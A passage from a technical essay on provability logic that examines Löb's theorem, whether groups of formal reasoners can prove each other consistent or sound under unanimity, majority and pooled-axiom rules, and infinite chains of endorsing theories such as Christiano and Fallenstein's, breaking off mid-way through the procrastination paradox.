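Ahrenbach changes the logic of knowledge and belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. The proof of the theorem needs self-reference and the conditions P1 to P3. Ahrenbach keeps P1, P2 and self-reference, the last because people can reason about self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach drops P3, which philosophers call positive introspection, the axiom that if you believe something, you believe that you believe it. Ahrenbach also drops negative introspection, the axiom that if you don't believe something, you believe that you don't, because keeping it would bring positive introspection back. Both axioms are dropped for knowledge as well as belief.

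Under the remaining axioms, whatever an agent knows is true, it believes whatever it knows, and its beliefs do not contradict each other. Ahrenbach offers two versions of the logic, which link belief and knowledge differently. In the stronger version, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. In the weaker version, an agent that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach calls both logics "Löb-safe".

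These axioms hold for every agent, and every agent knows them. So A knows that whatever B knows is true, B knows the same about A, and each knows it about itself. These assumptions would be inconsistent if "knows" were replaced with "can prove".

The knowledge axioms are also inconsistent for the agents Ahrenbach has in mind. Here Kφ means "the agent knows φ", and u is a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know u". The logic proves each line below.

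1. Ku → u, because whatever the agent knows is true.
2. u → ¬Ku, by the choice of u.
3. ¬Ku, from lines 1 and 2.
4. u, from line 3 and the choice of u.
5. Ku, from line 4 by P1.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, and the argument uses no form of introspection, so avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough to ensure consistency. The knowledge axioms are consistent if the agent cannot form sentences like u, but Ahrenbach rejects that restriction.

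Self-reference is less of a problem for belief. Let v be equivalent to "the agent does not believe v". If the agent believes v, it also believes that it does not believe v. This second belief is false, but without positive introspection the agent need not notice that it believes v, so its beliefs need not conflict. The visitor to Smullyan's island became inconsistent because he noticed what he believed.

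If we keep only the axioms for belief, A believes that B's beliefs are consistent, and B believes the same about A. The proof that such mutual trust is impossible needs the step "if A is inconsistent, B proves that it is". That step has no counterpart here, because B may not know what A believes. The members of such a group can believe each other consistent only because they don't fully know their own and each other's beliefs.

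Ahrenbach does not settle whether agents of this kind would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could cooperate by following the rules from Critch's theorem with belief in place of provability, because Payor's lemma requires only P1 and P2.

### Arithmetics that prove their own consistency

Another option is to weaken the members' arithmetic. The diagonal lemma lets us extend any theory with an axiom stating that "no contradiction follows from these axioms, including this one". Adding this axiom to PA makes the theory inconsistent. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard 2001) constructs weaker theories that remain consistent when they include such an axiom. Willard presents them as a partial explanation of how people find the energy and desire to prove theorems when no conventional theory can assume its own consistency.

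The theories' basic operations include subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the numbers they start from. The claim that x and y have a sum becomes "there is a z such that z − x = y". The theories can therefore discuss sums and products without assuming that they always exist. The theories still include all of PA's theorems of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", rewritten with these operations.

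Willard's main theories make different trade-offs:

| Theory | What it proves about large numbers | What it proves about its own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| IS(PA) | every two numbers have a sum | no tableau proof leads to a contradiction |
| ISREF(PA) | not even that every number has a successor | no ordinary proof leads to a contradiction |

A tableau proof starts from the assumption that the desired conclusion is false and breaks this assumption into simpler parts until every case is contradictory. Unlike an ordinary proof, it cannot prove a lemma and then apply it, and rewriting an ordinary proof without lemmas can make it enormously longer. IS(PA) cannot prove that numbers large enough to code such a long proof exist, so ruling out tableau contradictions does not let it rule out ordinary ones.

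Willard proves that both theories are consistent if PA is. The argument for ISREF(PA) shows why that theory cannot have an axiom that every number has a successor. Under its special axioms, for each sentence ψ and number m, if ψ has a proof that mentions no number above m, then ψ is true in the finite world whose only numbers are 0 to m. Suppose one of these claims fails, and take the smallest m for which one does. Then some ψ has such a proof but is false in the world of 0 to m. The ordinary axioms are all true in that world, since no operation leads out of it, so the proof must use a special axiom that is false there. But that axiom could be false only if a claim fails for a number smaller than m, which is impossible because m is the smallest. So no claim fails. The argument would break down with the successor axiom, because that axiom is false in the finite world.

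Two copies of IS(PA) or of ISREF(PA) endorse each other weakly, at least for the kind of proof in the table, because each copy proves its own consistency and therefore the other's. The no-circle theorem does not apply because it assumes more arithmetic than either theory has.

To get this, the copies give up much of ordinary mathematics. Two copies of ISREF(PA) cannot prove that there is no largest number. Copies of IS(PA) can prove that there are infinitely many primes, since PA proves that there is always a prime between n and 2n, and IS(PA) proves that 2n exists. But they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. They cannot even prove that every number has a square, since if (x + y)² always existed, the smaller number xy would too. So they cannot prove that a program for squaring numbers always produces an answer. Members of a group often need to know this kind of thing about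 each other's programs.

Strong endorsement is still impossible. Willard proves that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its soundness schema, even if we restrict the schema to claims that every number passes a mechanical check. ISREF(PA) does prove a slightly weaker schema, which says that if ψ is provable, then ψ holds for every number except those at or right next to the upper end of the number line.

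Willard's results can be improved only a little. Pavel Pudlák showed that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it also proves the basic facts about addition and multiplication, including that sums and products always exist. Robert Solovay extended this to theories like Willard's that prove only that every number has a successor.

### Endorsing short proofs

Members with full arithmetic can endorse each other if they endorse only proofs up to a fixed length. The formula □_B,n φ means that B has a proof of φ with at most n symbols. For any particular n, if A proves everything B proves within n symbols, then A can prove □_B,n φ → φ for every φ.

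The proof is a finite search. Only finitely many strings have at most n symbols, and A can check whether each one is a B-proof of φ. If one is, A proves φ by assumption, and the conditional follows. If none is, A can prove that the condition is false, and the conditional follows trivially. The proviso is also necessary, because if B has a short proof of φ, A can verify that it does and then use the conditional to prove φ.

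The proviso always holds when A and B are the same theory. Every reasoner can therefore prove its own soundness for proofs of up to a million symbols, or any other fixed length. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because a proof that φ has a proof of at most n symbols may itself need more than n symbols. (Critch's bounded version of the theorem requires one proof that covers all lengths at once, whereas A gives a separate proof for each n.)

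To endorse B in the weak form, A only needs to prove that B has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols (Con_n(B)). A can do this for any consistent B, even one it disagrees with. For example, PA + Con(PA) and the doubter D can weakly endorse each other for every n. They cannot endorse each other in the strong form once n is large enough to cover a proof of D's extra axiom, because PA + Con(PA) proves that axiom false.

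Repeating the argument that ruled out circles of full endorsement shows why these circles are harmless. Suppose that A proves Con_n(B) and B proves Con_n(A). If A had a contradiction of m symbols, B could verify it, and together with B's endorsement of A this would produce a contradiction in B. That contradiction would contain the verification and the proof of the endorsement, so it would typically be much longer than m symbols. A's endorsement of B rules it out only if its length is at most n. The argument therefore doesn't give A a proof of Con(A). It lets A conclude only that it has no contradictions of some length m smaller than n, which A could have proved by itself.

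Bounded endorsement is also transitive. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, considers theories R, S and T, where R endorses S and S endorses T for every n, with proofs whose length is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. R can then endorse T with proofs of polynomial length too. But R's guarantee about proofs in T depends on a guarantee about longer proofs in S. If each link squared the required length, a chain of three links would have to start with a guarantee for 10¹² symbols to end with one for 1,000.

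### What bounded endorsement costs

Checking every string is impractical because the number of strings grows exponentially with n. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that a theory's shortest proof of its own bounded consistency needs at least n^ε symbols, for some positive ε that may be less than 1.

The argument adapts Gödel's. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence δ equivalent to "δ has no proof of at most n symbols". If δ had such a proof, the theory could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute δ, so the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore has no proof of δ of at most n symbols. But δ has a short derivation from a suitable statement of the theory's bounded consistency, so any proof of that statement must also be long.

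*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains how to recover Gödel's second theorem from this bound. If A proves Con(A), which says that A has no contradiction of any length, then A can prove Con_n(A) by substituting n into the general statement. This takes about log n symbols, which is less than n^ε for large n.

Friedman also asked whether a polynomial number of symbols is enough. Pudlák proved that it is for PA, for ZF, and for a wide class of theories with finitely many axioms. A theory can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, though not for all its own sentences, and every sentence in a proof of n symbols has limited complexity. The theory can then prove that the axioms in such a proof are true and that the rules preserve truth, so the proof does not end in 0 = 1. This takes far fewer symbols than inspecting every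 possible proof.

The cost of an endorsement therefore depends on how the two members compare in strength:

| Relation between A and B | Length of A's shortest proof of Con_n(B) |
|---|---|
| A proves Con(B) | about log n |
| A and B are the same theory | at least n^ε, and at most polynomial for PA, ZF and many others |
| B proves Con(A) | at most exponential; Pudlák conjectures that it is more than polynomial |

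A weaker member can thus partly endorse a stronger one, though it can never do so fully. Even partial endorsement may require exponentially long proofs. Nobody has proved Pudlák's conjecture, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

A can have short proofs of bounded consistency even for some theories that prove more than A does. Pudlák reports an unpublished theorem of Pavel Hrubeš about a suitable theory S and any stronger theory T. There is a true sentence that T cannot prove, yet S has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for S plus that sentence. The sentence is artificial and refers to itself. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a more natural example. PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for PA plus its "slow consistency", a statement weaker than Con(PA) that PA still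 cannot prove.

The stronger member cannot always verify in advance that the weaker one will succeed. Let A be PA, and let B be PA + Con(PA). If B is consistent, A can prove Con_n(B) for every n, by exhaustive search if necessary. But according to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), B cannot prove, for any method, that it always produces such proofs. B proves that A is consistent, so it can trust A's proofs that particular mechanical checks succeed. If B could also prove that A proves Con_n(B) for every n, B could prove its own consistency.

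Bounded endorsement lets members use each other's work. Suppose B proves a general theorem about numbers, and A wants to apply it to a particular number m. B's proof for m is only slightly longer than its general proof, so a large enough bounded endorsement covers it, and A can accept the result for m. Pudlák proves that if A can construct suitable endorsements in polynomial time, it can also construct its proof for m in time polynomial in the number of digits of m, even when checking m directly would need a long search. A can do this for any number it chooses, but this does not let A prove the general theorem.

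The reassurance such an endorsement gives depends on its length. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* imagines a sceptic, Ulphia, who thinks only proofs of feasible length are meaningful. She trusts some much weaker theory than PA and wants to know whether it is worth searching for a contradiction in PA. If proofs of PA's bounded consistency in her theory must be longer than polynomial, any proof she can read will rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself, so she might reasonably keep searching for contradictions as long as that proof.

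The same difficulty can arise when reasoners endorse each other in a circle. A's proof that B is reliable for proofs of up to n symbols may itself be longer than n symbols. B's endorsement of A, which has the same limit, then does not cover the proof A used to endorse B.

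## Which limit on a group's proof about itself is correct

Whether a group can prove that it is reliable depends on what counts as a proof by the group. We might require every member to prove a statement, or only a majority. We might instead pool the members' axioms and accept whatever follows, even if no single member could derive it. The no-circle theorem is about proofs by individual members, and Critch's theorem about cooperation is about unanimous proofs, so the two don't conflict. But neither theorem determines what a majority or a pooled theory can prove.

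The groups below are finite, and endorsement means a proof of consistency, except where soundness is mentioned.

### When every member has to prove it

Consensus provability, Eφ, means that every member proves φ. It obeys the same three conditions as provability in a single theory:

- E1. If every member proves φ, then every member proves Eφ.
- E2. Every member proves E(φ → χ) → (Eφ → Eχ).
- E3. Every member proves Eφ → EEφ.

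The proof of Critch's theorem already relied on E1 and E2, so only E3 needs an argument.

For two members, E3 follows from the laws of CS, the logic of pairs of theories. Let □φ mean that the first member proves φ, and △φ that the second does. If both members prove φ, then by the laws of CS each member proves both □φ and △φ. Each therefore proves that both members prove φ, which is EEφ. In a larger group, the same laws hold for every pair.

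The proof of Löb's theorem needs only these three conditions and a self-referential sentence, so it also works with E in place of □. If every member proves "if we all prove φ, then φ", then every member proves φ. Every member must prove the conditional, because E1 applies only to sentences that every member has proved.

Carlson models, which Becker describes for CS, also show this. They consist of possible worlds in an order with no endless forward path. The sentence □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every later world in a certain set, and △φ is true if φ is true at every later world in another set. Eφ is therefore true if φ is true at every later world in either set. This condition has the same form as those for □ and △, but uses a larger set, so E obeys Löb's theorem for the same reason they do.

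Critch described the theorems that all members share as a theory of their own, for members that add finitely many axioms to PA. A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* extends this to members that add infinitely many. The shared theory adds one axiom to PA for each way of choosing a finite set of axioms from every member. This axiom states that all the sentences in at least one of the chosen sets are true. The resulting theory proves exactly the theorems that the members share. A computer can list its axioms, so the shared theory is itself a reasoner.

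### What a unanimous group cannot prove

Now let φ be ⊥. E⊥ means that every member is inconsistent, so E⊥ → ⊥ means that at least one member is consistent. By Löb's theorem for E, if every member proves that at least one of them is consistent, then they are all inconsistent. So in any group with at least one consistent member, some member cannot rule out that they are all inconsistent.

The unanimity result implies the no-circle theorem, because every member of a circle proves a particular member consistent, and therefore proves that at least one member is. It also rules out groups in which every member proves that at least one member is consistent, but some cannot prove which. For example, suppose that neither Con(A) nor Con(B) implies the other over PA. A third member with PA's axioms plus "A is consistent or B is consistent" would prove that at least one of them is consistent, but could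 not prove which.

A group can still come close to proving its own soundness. Suppose that one member of a group of ten reasons in PA and the other nine reason in S₁, which is PA plus the soundness schema for PA. Each of the nine proves Eφ → φ for every sentence φ, because if all ten prove φ, then PA does. So every member except the one that reasons in PA can prove that whatever the group agrees on is true. But the group agrees only on what PA proves, so the nine are proving the soundness of PA, not of S₁.

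Confirming that they agree on φ gives the members no common knowledge they didn't already have. Logicians say φ is common knowledge when everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end, which often matters in studies of group knowledge. E3 gives this whole series as soon as every member proves φ.

The later levels are weaker than the first. For example, two members might both have the axioms of the doubter, D, which are those of PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Each can prove that every theory containing PA is inconsistent, including both of theirs. So both prove E⊥, the statement that both prove ⊥, and EE⊥ is true. But both are consistent, so neither proves ⊥, and E⊥ is false. This cannot happen with ordinary knowledge, because whatever people know is true, so if everyone knows that everyone knows φ, then everyone knows φ.

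### What the unanimity result assumes

The result depends on a program being able to list each member's axioms. *On provability logics of Niebergall arithmetic* (Dvorkin, 2024) describes a pair of theories, found by Karl-Georg Niebergall, that shows why. Let N be PA plus every true sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical check". Let N′ be PA plus Con(N).

N′ endorses N, because Con(N) is one of its axioms. All the axioms of both theories are true, so N′ is consistent. Con(N′) is therefore a true sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", which makes it one of N's axioms. So N and N′ endorse each other, and both are sound. Each can also prove that the theory of their shared theorems is consistent.

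The pair does not contradict the unanimity result, because no program can list N's axioms. N proves Con(N′), but N′ cannot prove that N does so. To prove that Con(N′) is one of N's axioms, N′ would have to prove Con(N′), which it cannot do. Mutual endorsement would therefore be possible if one member had an oracle that identified all true sentences of this form.

The usual laws for pairs of theories do not hold here. Dvorkin reports that PA and N obey a logic called GLB. In this logic, whenever the weaker theory fails to prove something, the stronger theory can prove that it fails. Sierra Miranda and Studer describe logics of this kind as "in some sense orthogonal" to CS. Niebergall's example also does not depend on N′ having an axiom about N. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, gives a version in which the partner theory is PA plus a form of PA's soundness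 schema.

The limit also applies only to members with enough arithmetic. Pakhomov's example is a set theory that has a separate axiom for the existence of each whole number but cannot prove that every number has a successor. Any finite selection of its axioms is true in some finite world. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so no proof in the theory ends in a contradiction. Pakhomov shows that the theory can prove its own consistency, so any number of copies could agree that they are all consistent. Pakhomov regards this theory as more natural than Willard's earlier examples, which have some axioms that refer to themselves.

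Finally, □ has to mean ordinary provability. In *Peano's Smart Children*, Visser (1989) studied systems that have the same theorems as PA but include a procedure for correcting themselves. These systems prove their own consistency, so copies of one also prove each other consistent. But this consistency claim is about provability after correction. Since the systems have only PA's theorems, none of them can prove Con(PA) in its ordinary form.

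### When the members pool their axioms

The pooled theory can prove things that no member proves, including things about the members. Consider a group of two:

- A is PA plus the axiom "if PA is consistent, then B is consistent".
- B is PA plus Con(PA).

Both extra axioms are true, so both members are sound. The pooled theory proves Con(B) in one step, because B contributes the premise that PA is consistent and A contributes the conditional.

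The pooled theory also proves Con(A). B endorses the doubter D, so the pooled theory does too. D proves A's extra axiom, because D proves that PA is inconsistent and a conditional with a false premise is true. Any contradiction in A would therefore also be a contradiction in D, so the pooled theory proves that A is consistent.

Neither member can prove Con(B). For B, this follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For A, it follows from the fact that D is consistent and proves everything A proves. D proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that B is inconsistent, so D cannot also prove Con(B). Therefore A cannot prove it either.

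The pooled theory cannot prove its own consistency either. All its axioms are true, so it is consistent. A program can also list them, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies. The table shows which theory proves which claim.

| Theory | A is consistent | B is consistent | The pooled theory is consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no |
| B | yes | no | no |
| Pooled theory | yes | yes | no |

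If we count whatever follows from the members' combined axioms as proved by the group, then the group can therefore prove that every member is consistent, including one that no member can endorse.

If one member already proves everything the pooled theory proves, the pooled theory cannot endorse that member unless both are inconsistent. This happens on a ladder of consistency statements, where pooling the axioms gives only the top member's theorems. For the pooled theory to endorse everyone, at least two members must contribute something the others lack. A's contribution is an unusual belief to hold alone, since A does not prove or refute PA's consistency but does prove what would follow from it.

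Pooling is less useful for soundness. Suppose the pooled theory of A and B proves the soundness schema for A. Let β be B's one extra axiom, Con(PA). Whenever the pooled theory proves a sentence φ, A proves β → φ, and the pooled theory can prove this general fact. So from the assumption that it proves φ, the pooled theory can derive β → φ by the soundness schema for A, and then φ, since β is one of its axioms. It would therefore prove its own soundness schema, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

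This argument applies whenever all but one of the members add only finitely many axioms to PA, because β can be the conjunction of those axioms. If the pooled theory of such a group is consistent, it cannot prove every member sound, though it may prove every member consistent.

Pooling also introduces a risk that unanimity avoids. The axioms of B and D contradict each other, so their pooled theory proves every sentence, including the claims that B, D and the pooled theory itself are consistent. A pooled theory's proof that its members are consistent is therefore a reason to believe it only for someone who already trusts all the axioms together. That trust assumes the pooled theory is consistent, which is a stronger assumption than the consistency of each member, and a pooled theory can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

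Conflict has a milder effect when members pool evidence rather than axioms. In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) count someone as knowing a claim if they have true evidence for it that none of their other evidence contradicts. When members share evidence, one person's misleading evidence may undermine what another knew, so a group can know less than any of its members. Baltag and colleagues consider this realistic, because people who cannot tell which of their beliefs amount to knowledge have to share all their evidence. Pooling axioms, by contrast, never loses a theorem, but a single conflict among the axioms makes every theorem worthless as evidence.

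### When a majority is enough

Majority voting falls between unanimity and pooling. A group proves φ by majority if more than half its members prove φ. The set of sentences proved this way need not be closed under deduction, so the group may prove some premises by majority without proving a sentence that follows from them.

This example uses the ladder in which P₀ is PA and each later theory is PA plus the statement that the previous theory is consistent. Let X, Y and Z be three members of the group, each with the axioms of PA plus the sentences marked "yes" in its column.

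| Sentence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA is consistent | yes | no | yes |
| If PA is consistent, then P₁ is consistent | yes | yes | no |
| If P₁ is consistent, then P₂ is consistent | no | yes | yes |

A "no" in the table means that the member cannot prove the sentence. X proves that P₁ is consistent, so it has the same theorems as P₂. X cannot prove the last sentence in the table, because it would then prove its own consistency. The doubter D proves everything Y proves and also proves that PA is inconsistent, so Y cannot prove that PA is consistent. All of Z's theorems follow from P₁ plus the axiom "P₁ is inconsistent", which is false but creates no contradiction. That theory refutes the second sentence in the table, so Z cannot prove that sentence.

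Two of the three members prove that PA is consistent, and two prove that if PA is consistent, then P₁ is too. Only X proves that P₁ is consistent, so each premise has majority support but the conclusion does not.

The group could accept whatever follows from its majority theorems. It would then have all three sentences in the table, which together imply that P₂ is consistent. Since X has the same theorems as P₂, the group could conclude that X is consistent, which no member can prove. It could prove Y and Z consistent by the method used for A above. Every axiom in this argument has majority support, so a group can endorse all its members without relying on anything that only one of them believes. As with pooling, the group could not prove that the resulting theory is consistent.

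This procedure can also make the group inconsistent. This happens if D replaces Y, and P₁ plus "P₁ is inconsistent" replaces Z. All three members are still consistent, and each sentence in the first two rows is still proved by two of them. But D and the new Z both prove that P₁ is inconsistent. The group now proves by majority that PA is consistent, that if PA is consistent then P₁ is consistent, and that P₁ is inconsistent. Theorists of collective judgment call this pattern the discursive dilemma.

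### Löb's theorem for majorities

E2 fails when "every member proves" becomes "a majority proves", because majority theorems are not closed under deduction. It might seem that Löb's theorem also fails, and that a majority could therefore prove that majority rule is sound.

The members of a majority cannot all prove Mφ → φ unless they all already prove φ, where Mφ means "a majority proves φ". Suppose every member of some majority S proves Mφ → φ. If everyone in S proves φ, then a majority proves φ, so each member of S can prove "if all of S prove φ, then φ". By the unanimity result, applied to S as a group, every member of S already proves φ.

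The same approach covers consistency. Suppose that every member of a majority, S, proves that more than half the group's members are individually consistent. Any two majorities share at least one member, so each member of S can infer that at least one member of S is consistent. By the unanimity result, every member of S is then inconsistent.

General incompleteness results would not have settled which limit is correct. In *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, Kurahashi (2025) shows that Gödel's second theorem is a collection of theorems, each ruling out a proof of a particular version of consistency under particular conditions. A theory might prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1, or it might prove, for each sentence φ, that it does not prove both φ and ¬φ. These two versions are equivalent for ordinary provability.

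The two versions can differ for unusual kinds of provability. Kogure and Kurahashi point out in *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* (2026) that a theory can prove the first version but not the second under Mostowski's notion of proof, which excludes proofs of 0 = 1.

Majority provability lacks a different property, closure under conjunction. Two sentences can each have majority support when their conjunction does not. Majority provability still satisfies the counterpart of E3, and if PA proves φ → χ, any majority that proves φ also proves χ. For a single theory, Kurahashi shows that conditions like these rule out a proof that φ and ¬φ are never both provable, but do not in general rule out a proof that 0 = 1 is not provable. Adding closure under conjunction would rule out both proofs. For majority provability, the argument about S rules out both without that closure.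 If a majority proved "no majority of us proves 0 = 1", it would have proved M⊥ → ⊥, so all its members would prove ⊥.

### How many members can vouch for how many

The results for unanimity and majorities are special cases of a more general result. Suppose a group has n members, and k of them each prove "at least m of us are consistent". If k + m is greater than n, any m members must include at least one of the k. Each of the k can therefore prove that at least one of the k is consistent, so by the unanimity result all k are inconsistent.

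If k + m is at most n, there is no such obstacle. If k members reason in P₁ and the others reason in PA, each of the k can prove that PA is consistent, and therefore that at least n − k members are. In a group of 100, one member can prove that 99 are consistent, and 51 members can all prove that 49 are. But if 51 members all prove that 50 are consistent, those 51 are inconsistent.

This trade-off applies to what the members prove individually. Pooling avoids it because the pooled theory is another reasoner, usually stronger than any member. In the example with A and B, the pooled theory endorses both members, but none of the three endorses the pooled theory.

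The table applies these results to limits that one might propose for a group.

| Proposed limit | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No group can prove any of its members consistent | Wrong | P₁ proves PA consistent, and the pooled theory of A and B proves both A and B consistent |
| Every member can have an endorser in the group if their axioms differ enough | Wrong for consistent members | The endorsements would include a circle |
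| The members cannot all prove that at least one of them is consistent | Correct if any member is consistent | Löb's theorem holds for E |
| No member can prove that whatever the group agrees on is true | Wrong | S₁ can prove this, sentence by sentence, if another member reasons in PA |
| A majority cannot prove that a majority is consistent | Correct if anyone in the majority that gives the proof is consistent | Any two majorities share a member |
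| A group can prove its members consistent but not its pooled theory | Correct for some groups | No consistent pooled theory proves its own consistency, but it endorses every member only if no member proves everything it does |
| A pooled theory can prove all its members sound | Wrong for a consistent pooled theory if all members but one add finitely many axioms to PA | It would also prove itself sound |
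| Members learn more by confirming that they agree | Wrong | Eφ implies EEφ, and EEφ can be true when Eφ is false |

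## Whether an infinite group avoids the limit

Every finite group of consistent reasoners has a member without an endorser, but an infinite group need not. The simplest example is the endless ladder of consistency statements, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, in which every member has an endorser.

Pooling axioms also achieves more. On the strong ladder, each member proves the soundness schema for the one below, so the pooled theory of an endless ladder proves the schema for every member. The pooled theory of a finite ladder cannot, because it has the same theorems as the top member. But even the endless ladder's pooled theory cannot prove the single sentence "every member is consistent". A proof of a contradiction in the pooled theory would use only finitely many axioms, so some member would already be inconsistent. The pooled theory can prove this, so if it also proved the sentence, it would prove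 its own consistency.

Both ladders still end at the bottom, since PA endorses no member of the group. An agent that wants to start an endless series of successors, each building the next, needs a sequence that runs the other way, in which T₀ endorses T₁, T₁ endorses T₂, and so on. This sequence contains no circle, so the no-circle theorem does not exclude it.

The obvious way to define an infinite group, letting each Tₙ be PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, makes every member inconsistent. The diagonal lemma can define all the members at once, but Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin that such a definition has only one solution, up to provable equivalence. A group whose members are all inconsistent is a solution, because if Tₙ₊₁ proves everything, its soundness schema lets Tₙ prove everything too. It is therefore the only solution.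 Defining Tₙ as PA plus Con(Tₙ₊₁) fails in the same way.

### A line of sound reasoners

Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a definition that works in 2013, as described by Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. They make each endorsement conditional. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom

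ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁).

Assume that ZFC is consistent. Then ψ(n) is true for each particular n, and PA can prove each instance by a direct check of n. So Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).

The members are also consistent. To show this, suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. PA can refute ψ(n), the premise of Tₙ's extra axiom, so that axiom adds nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus Con(PA), which is P₁. Repeating this step back to T₀ shows that T₀ is equivalent to Pₙ. ZFC can carry out this argument, and it also proves every Pₙ consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

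Suppose T₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC would prove this, and would then prove its own consistency, so ZFC would be inconsistent, contrary to our assumption. T₀ is therefore consistent. So is T₁, since otherwise T₀ would prove both Con(T₁) and its negation. The same reasoning shows that each later theory is consistent. Every extra axiom is then true, so every member is sound.

ψ(n) can refer to proofs in T₀ instead of ZFC. PA can then prove that if T₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to some Pₙ. So anyone who trusts the ladder of consistency statements can trust the line.

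Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had proved much earlier that a program can list a sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. They were answering a question from the logician Haim Gaifman, according to Łełyk and Walsh.

Each member of Christiano and Fallenstein's line is weaker than the one before. Tₙ₊₁'s extra axiom says that every number passes a mechanical check, and a weak endorser can accept claims of that form. So Tₙ proves everything Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent. However, Fallenstein points out that strength eventually stops declining when measured by proof-theoretic ordinals, which indicate roughly how far past the whole numbers a theory can justify induction. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so all members from some point on have the same one. Fallenstein conjectures that every member has the same ordinal as PA.

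An agent that reasons in T₀ can therefore start an endless line of successors, but only for goals that a weak endorsement covers. One such goal is never destroying the world, provided that a bounded calculation can check whether the world has survived up to any given time.

### Why PA cannot prove that every endorsement holds

For each n, PA can prove that Tₙ endorses Tₙ₊₁, because this only requires checking one proof. But PA cannot prove the general statement that every member endorses the next. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that PA cannot prove the corresponding statement for any computable sequence of consistent reasoners.

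To see why, suppose PA does prove it for some line, and also proves that every member includes PA's axioms. Let U be PA plus the axiom "some Tₖ is consistent". The following argument works in U.

1. Some Tₖ is consistent, by U's extra axiom.
2. Tₖ proves Con(Tₖ₊₁), so it proves that some member is consistent.
3. Tₖ includes PA, so it proves all of U's axioms.
4. A contradiction in U would therefore give a contradiction in Tₖ, so U is consistent.

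U proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the sentence "some Tₖ is consistent". Since PA is sound, every member of the line is inconsistent.

Pakhomov and Walsh give a similar proof, but in place of U's axiom they use the claim that there is a line of this kind whose first member is consistent. They remove the first member and show that the rest satisfies the same claim. U does not need this step because its axiom can refer to any member. Their proof also relies on each member including the base theory, although their claim does not state this.

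The limit on finite groups does not apply to Christiano and Fallenstein's infinite line. In a finite group with at least one consistent member, the members cannot all prove that at least one of them is consistent. In the infinite line, every member is sound and proves that the next member is consistent, so they all prove that at least one of them is consistent.

The members of a finite group can confirm that they all prove something by checking one proof from each. An infinite group would need a general argument covering infinitely many proofs. If PA can formalize such an argument, the limit still applies, because step 2 requires only that each member proves some member consistent.

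### Lines in which each member proves the next sound

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted stronger endorsements, so that an agent could trust everything its successor proved. They built a sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the soundness schema for the next. Albert Visser had built such a sequence in 1988.

We can get one by changing Christiano and Fallenstein's definition. Let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom ψ(n) → (□_Tₙ₊₁ φ → φ) for every φ. The proof of consistency is almost the same. If ZFC were inconsistent, T₀ would be equivalent to some member of the strong ladder, and ZFC proves every member of that ladder consistent.

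The first theory in such a line, T₀, contains all the others, because a strong endorser proves everything that the member it endorses proves. The pooled theory is therefore T₀. But no member endorses T₀, because that would complete a circle of endorsements.

Fallenstein notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories are unsound. In the version defined here, every member proves the false statement "ZFC is inconsistent."

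Let Tₙ′ be Tₙ plus Con(ZFC). Since Con(ZFC) implies ψ(n), Tₙ′ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ unconditionally. Tₙ′ also has Con(ZFC) as an axiom, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not refute Con(ZFC), which is equivalent to Con(Tₙ₊₁′). PA can verify this argument for all n at once. By the theorem above, every Tₙ′ is inconsistent, so every Tₙ refutes Con(ZFC).

If ZFC were inconsistent, ψ(n) would fail for some n, and Tₙ would be equivalent to PA, which endorses no one. Each member therefore trusts the next while wrongly believing that the chain of endorsements eventually breaks. Christiano and Fallenstein's theories are sound, so they do not prove this falsehood. But they cannot prove ZFC consistent, because PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, so is every member of their line, and so a member that proved Con(ZFC) would also prove its own consistency.

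### Why no computable line of this kind is sound

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows that a different definition would not avoid the problem. Suppose there is an endless line of agents, numbered from 0, and one of them needs to press a button. Let λₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n reasons in Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves λₙ.

If each theory proves the next sound, Tₙ can prove λₙ as follows.

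1. If agent n + 1 presses the button, then λₙ is true.
2. If agent n + 1 does not press it, then Tₙ₊₁ proves λₙ₊₁, by the agent's rule.
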